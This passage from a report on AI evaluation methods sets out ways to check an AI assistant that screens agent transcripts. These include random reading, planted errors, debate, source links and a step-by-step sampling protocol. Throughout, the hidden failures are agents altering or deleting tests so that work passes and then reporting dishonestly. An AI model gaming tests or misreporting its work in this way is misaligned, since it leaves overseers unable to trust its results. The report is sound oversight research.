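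In a debate, the model assigned to argue that the agent was dishonest must do so even when the agent was honest. If 100 of 10,000 runs contain a hidden failure, and this model convinces the evaluator in 90 of them and in 5 percent of the 9,900 clean runs, the evaluator would uphold 585 accusations, of which 495 would be false. Debate may therefore be more useful for a small set of doubtful cases than for screening every run.

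Studies by Jain et al. and Recchia et al. tested a simpler version of debate, in which people read opposing cases but the two sides didn't reply to each other. Neither found a significant overall gain. These results are weak evidence about full debate, which relies on replies to expose omissions.

### Reading unflagged transcripts at random

None of these procedures will uncover the 40 hidden failures among the 9,800 transcripts that the assistant didn't forward. To look for them, an evaluator can number those transcripts, use a random number generator to pick some, and read them in full. The assistant should not be involved in the selection.

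Suppose at first that she recognises every failure she reads. If she reads 300 of the 9,800, any given failure has a chance of 9,500/9,800, or about 0.969, of not being in her sample. The chance that all 40 are missing is roughly this number multiplied by itself 40 times:

P(finding none) ≈ (9,500/9,800)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.29

She therefore has about a 71 percent chance of finding at least one. With 700 transcripts, the chance of finding none is about (9,100/9,800)⁴⁰, or 0.05, so her chance of finding at least one rises to about 95 percent. The formula slightly overstates the chance of finding none, because each failure outside the sample leaves one fewer place there for the others, but the difference is too small to change the rounded answers.

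If she recognises only 44 percent of failures, the rate at which experts caught planted errors in a study of teaching videos, the calculation becomes:

P(finding none) ≈ (1 − 0.44 × n/9,800)⁴⁰

where n is the number of transcripts she reads. Her chance of finding at least one then falls to about 42 percent with 300 transcripts and 72 percent with 700. She would need about 1,600 for a 95 percent chance.

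Finding a failure proves that the assistant missed something, but it is weak evidence of how much. A reader who misses nothing and finds one failure in 300 transcripts would estimate about 33 in the whole group, but the true number could plausibly be anything up to about 180. If the reader finds none in 300, they can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only numbers above about 95, or above about 40 if they find none in 700.

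A 10,000-token transcript takes about half an hour to read, so reading 300 of them takes about 150 hours and reading 700 takes about 350. At a million tokens each, 300 transcripts would take about 15,000 hours.

An evaluator can read fewer runs if she knows where failures are likely to be. Suppose a plain text search finds that the agent edited a test file in 1,000 of the 9,800 runs, usually for good reasons, and that these 1,000 include all 40 failures. Reading 75 of them at random gives her about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one failure, slightly better than reading 700 at random from all 9,800. The search follows a fixed rule, so it doesn't depend on the assistant's judgement. However, it would miss an agent that cheated without editing a test file, so she should also read some of the other 8,800 runs.

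METR's investigators have used random sampling to test whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant transcripts. Evaluators can test an AI assistant's selection the same way.

### Planted errors

Random reading can find what the assistant missed only if the evaluator recognises a failure when she sees one. To test this, a colleague can plant errors in her material:

1. The colleague changes some of the assistant's outputs, or alters some transcripts, and keeps a private list of the changes.
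2. The evaluator works through the material without knowing which items are planted.
3. The colleague counts how many planted errors she caught and how many correct items she wrongly rejected.
4. The colleague removes the planted items before anyone calculates the results.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tried this with an AI judge that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and recorded how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They had told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

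The analysis used 26 planted errors, and an error counted as caught when an expert disagreed with the score. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors, but they also disagreed with 10 percent of the AI's correct scores. They caught 51 percent of the errors that were too favourable to a video and 40 percent of those that were too critical.

The experts missed more than half of the planted errors, even though they had already rated each video themselves, which should have made a wrong score easier to notice. Most didn't change their own ratings, though, so many of the missed errors didn't affect their final scores. An evaluator who only approves or rejects an assistant's verdict has no earlier rating to keep.

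This study is closer to AI evaluation than the experiment with criminal cases, because the experts were checking an AI judge. But they were teachers rating videos, and the share of the AI's mistakes they caught may not apply to people who read agent transcripts. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking legal requirements with an AI caught most of its mistakes, so the share evidently varies between tasks.

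A catch rate for planted errors may not carry over to natural errors, even within one task. Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that an expert could verify from the video, but natural errors can require outside knowledge. One biology video placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division, the kind of error the screening would have excluded. All 12 experts accepted the explanation in their first ratings, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge detected the mistake, but if it hadn't, a false "accurate" score would probably have gone unnoticed.

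The experts were also more likely to catch larger errors, spotting 55 percent of planted scores that were four points off but only 29 percent of those two points off. If an AI's natural mistakes are mostly small, a test that plants large ones will overstate how alert the AI's users are.

A colleague can plant only the kinds of error she thinks of, which is also a limit when calibrating an assistant. A real agent may also hide an altered test in a way that looks reasonable to a person who has spent months reading a model's summaries.

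This makes it risky to use the catch rate for planted failures to correct the count of natural ones. Suppose an evaluator catches 44 percent of planted failures and finds 22 natural ones. Dividing 22 by 0.44 suggests she read 50 natural failures. If she catches only 22 percent of natural failures, she read 100. A low catch rate for planted failures is a clear warning, but a high rate is much weaker evidence that the check works.

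Planting errors also takes time, because someone has to make them believable and keep them out of the results. False alarms create more work. If an AI makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 outputs and evaluators perform like these experts, they will catch four or five of them and dispute 99 correct outputs. But regular planted errors may keep evaluators alert when natural ones are rare.

### Source links, other suppliers, fixed questions and unaided work

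Four further procedures are easier to add to existing work, though the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

The assistant links each statement in a summary to its source by attaching a quotation and its position in the transcript. A program confirms that the quoted lines exist, and the evaluator opens a random sample of links to check whether the lines support the statements. If 5 percent of the statements are unsupported, opening 60 links gives her about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. Links should help for the same reason, but only if they lead to the exact line rather than to a whole file. Adding them takes little extra work, but a summary whose links are all correct can still leave out the altered test.

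The evaluator runs two unrelated assistants from different suppliers on the same transcripts, without showing either one the other's output, and reads the cases on which they disagree. This helps when one assistant misses problems that the other finds. It requires a second set of model runs and may require permission to send confidential transcripts to another company. Since models from different developers often make the same mistakes, the evaluator should also read some cases on which the assistants agree.

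*Questions fixed in advance.* Before consulting the assistant, the evaluator writes down what she wants to know, what would count as a failure, and what evidence would change her mind, and dates the list. This takes perhaps an hour and prevents the assistant from framing the evaluation first, as it did when it proposed "task completed" as a category. She can add questions as she learns from what she reads, but she keeps them on a separate list so that readers can see which ones came after the assistant's suggestions. Recchia and colleagues found that questions written by the AI under examination didn't help people detect its mistakes, but they didn't test questions that people had fixed in advance.

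*Regular unaided work.* Each evaluator reads some raw transcripts every month without an AI assistant, and a colleague compares her findings with those from assisted work. This is meant to preserve skill and reveal any loss of it. The colonoscopy studies give conflicting estimates of that loss. Unaided work may also not be fully independent, because people can pick up an AI's bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that a warning reduces this effect, though warnings didn't stop Jain and colleagues' raters from over-relying on wrong explanations. Reading random transcripts already counts as unaided work, so an organisation that does it regularly may need little extra time.

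The tests behind all these procedures differ in how closely they resemble AI evaluation:

| Procedure | Who took part in the closest test | Did they judge an AI's output? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Laypeople deciding criminal cases | No |
| Arguments for and against | Laypeople reporting illegal posts | No |
| AI debate | Crowdworkers reading opposing cases, without replies | Yes |
| Random reading | METR's investigators, in real work without a comparison group | Yes |
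| Planted errors | Experts with teaching experience | Yes, an AI judge's scores |
| Source links | Crowdworkers reading quotations without a verdict | Yes |
| Different suppliers | Nobody; researchers compared the models' errors | No human verdicts |
| Questions fixed in advance | Freelancers using AI-written questions instead | Yes |
| Regular unaided work | Doctors performing colonoscopies | No |

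Only random reading has a result here from professional AI evaluators, and that was a single investigation rather than an experiment.

### A protocol for the 10,000 transcripts

The evaluator in the transcript example reported a failure rate of 0.6 percent instead of 1 percent because she read only the 200 transcripts that the assistant forwarded. She could use part of the same reading time for transcripts it did not forward.

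1. **Fix the questions.** Before opening the assistant, she writes: "Did the agent change how its work would be tested, and did it report this honestly?" She lists the actions that would count, such as editing a test, deleting it or replacing the program that runs it.
2. **Check the material.** A program confirms that all 10,000 transcripts are present and that each includes the agent's file edits. A plain text search marks every run in which a test file changed.
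3. **Let the assistant select.** An assistant from another developer, if security rules allow it, forwards 200 transcripts. For each, it prepares a summary that links every claim to a line, but the evaluator doesn't open these summaries yet.
4. **Draw the reading list.** A random number generator picks 100 of the 200 forwarded transcripts. It also picks 75 of the 1,000 unforwarded runs with an edited test file, and 25 of the other 8,800.
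5. **Plant errors.** A colleague adds ten transcripts with altered tests and shuffles the whole list. The evaluator doesn't know which transcripts the assistant forwarded or which are planted.
6. **Judge first.** She reads each transcript, leaving the agent's final report until last, and locks her verdict.
7. **Compare.** She opens the assistant's summaries, follows the links where they conflict with her verdict, and records any change with a reason. A second person settles the remaining disagreements.
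8. **Calculate and report.** The colleague removes the planted transcripts and scales up each group separately. The report gives the first and final verdicts, the number of planted errors caught, and the name and version of the assistant.

If she recognises every failure, she will find about 30 in the 100 forwarded transcripts she reads, which suggests 60 in all 200. She will also find about three in the 75 with edited tests, which suggests 40 in that group of 1,000. On average, this gives an estimate of 100 failures, or 1 percent, and she reads hardly more than before.

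The estimate is uncertain, because three failures among 75 transcripts could mean anywhere from roughly 10 to 110 in the group. She also sees only half of the failures the assistant forwarded, so she learns less about how agents conceal them. If she needs every available example, she can read the other 100 forwarded transcripts afterwards, though this takes more time.

The ten planted errors are only a rough check. If she catches eight, her real catch rate for errors of that type could be from about 44 to 97 percent. If she catches three, the organisation should have someone else reread the transcripts before publishing a number.

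She reads the 25 transcripts from the other 8,800 in case the text search missed a whole class of failures. If one in ten of those runs contained such a failure, she would have about a 93 percent chance of seeing at least one. If only ten of the 8,800 did, the chance would be less than 3 percent. An evaluator who needs to rule out failures that rare has to read far more transcripts or find another fixed rule that narrows the search.
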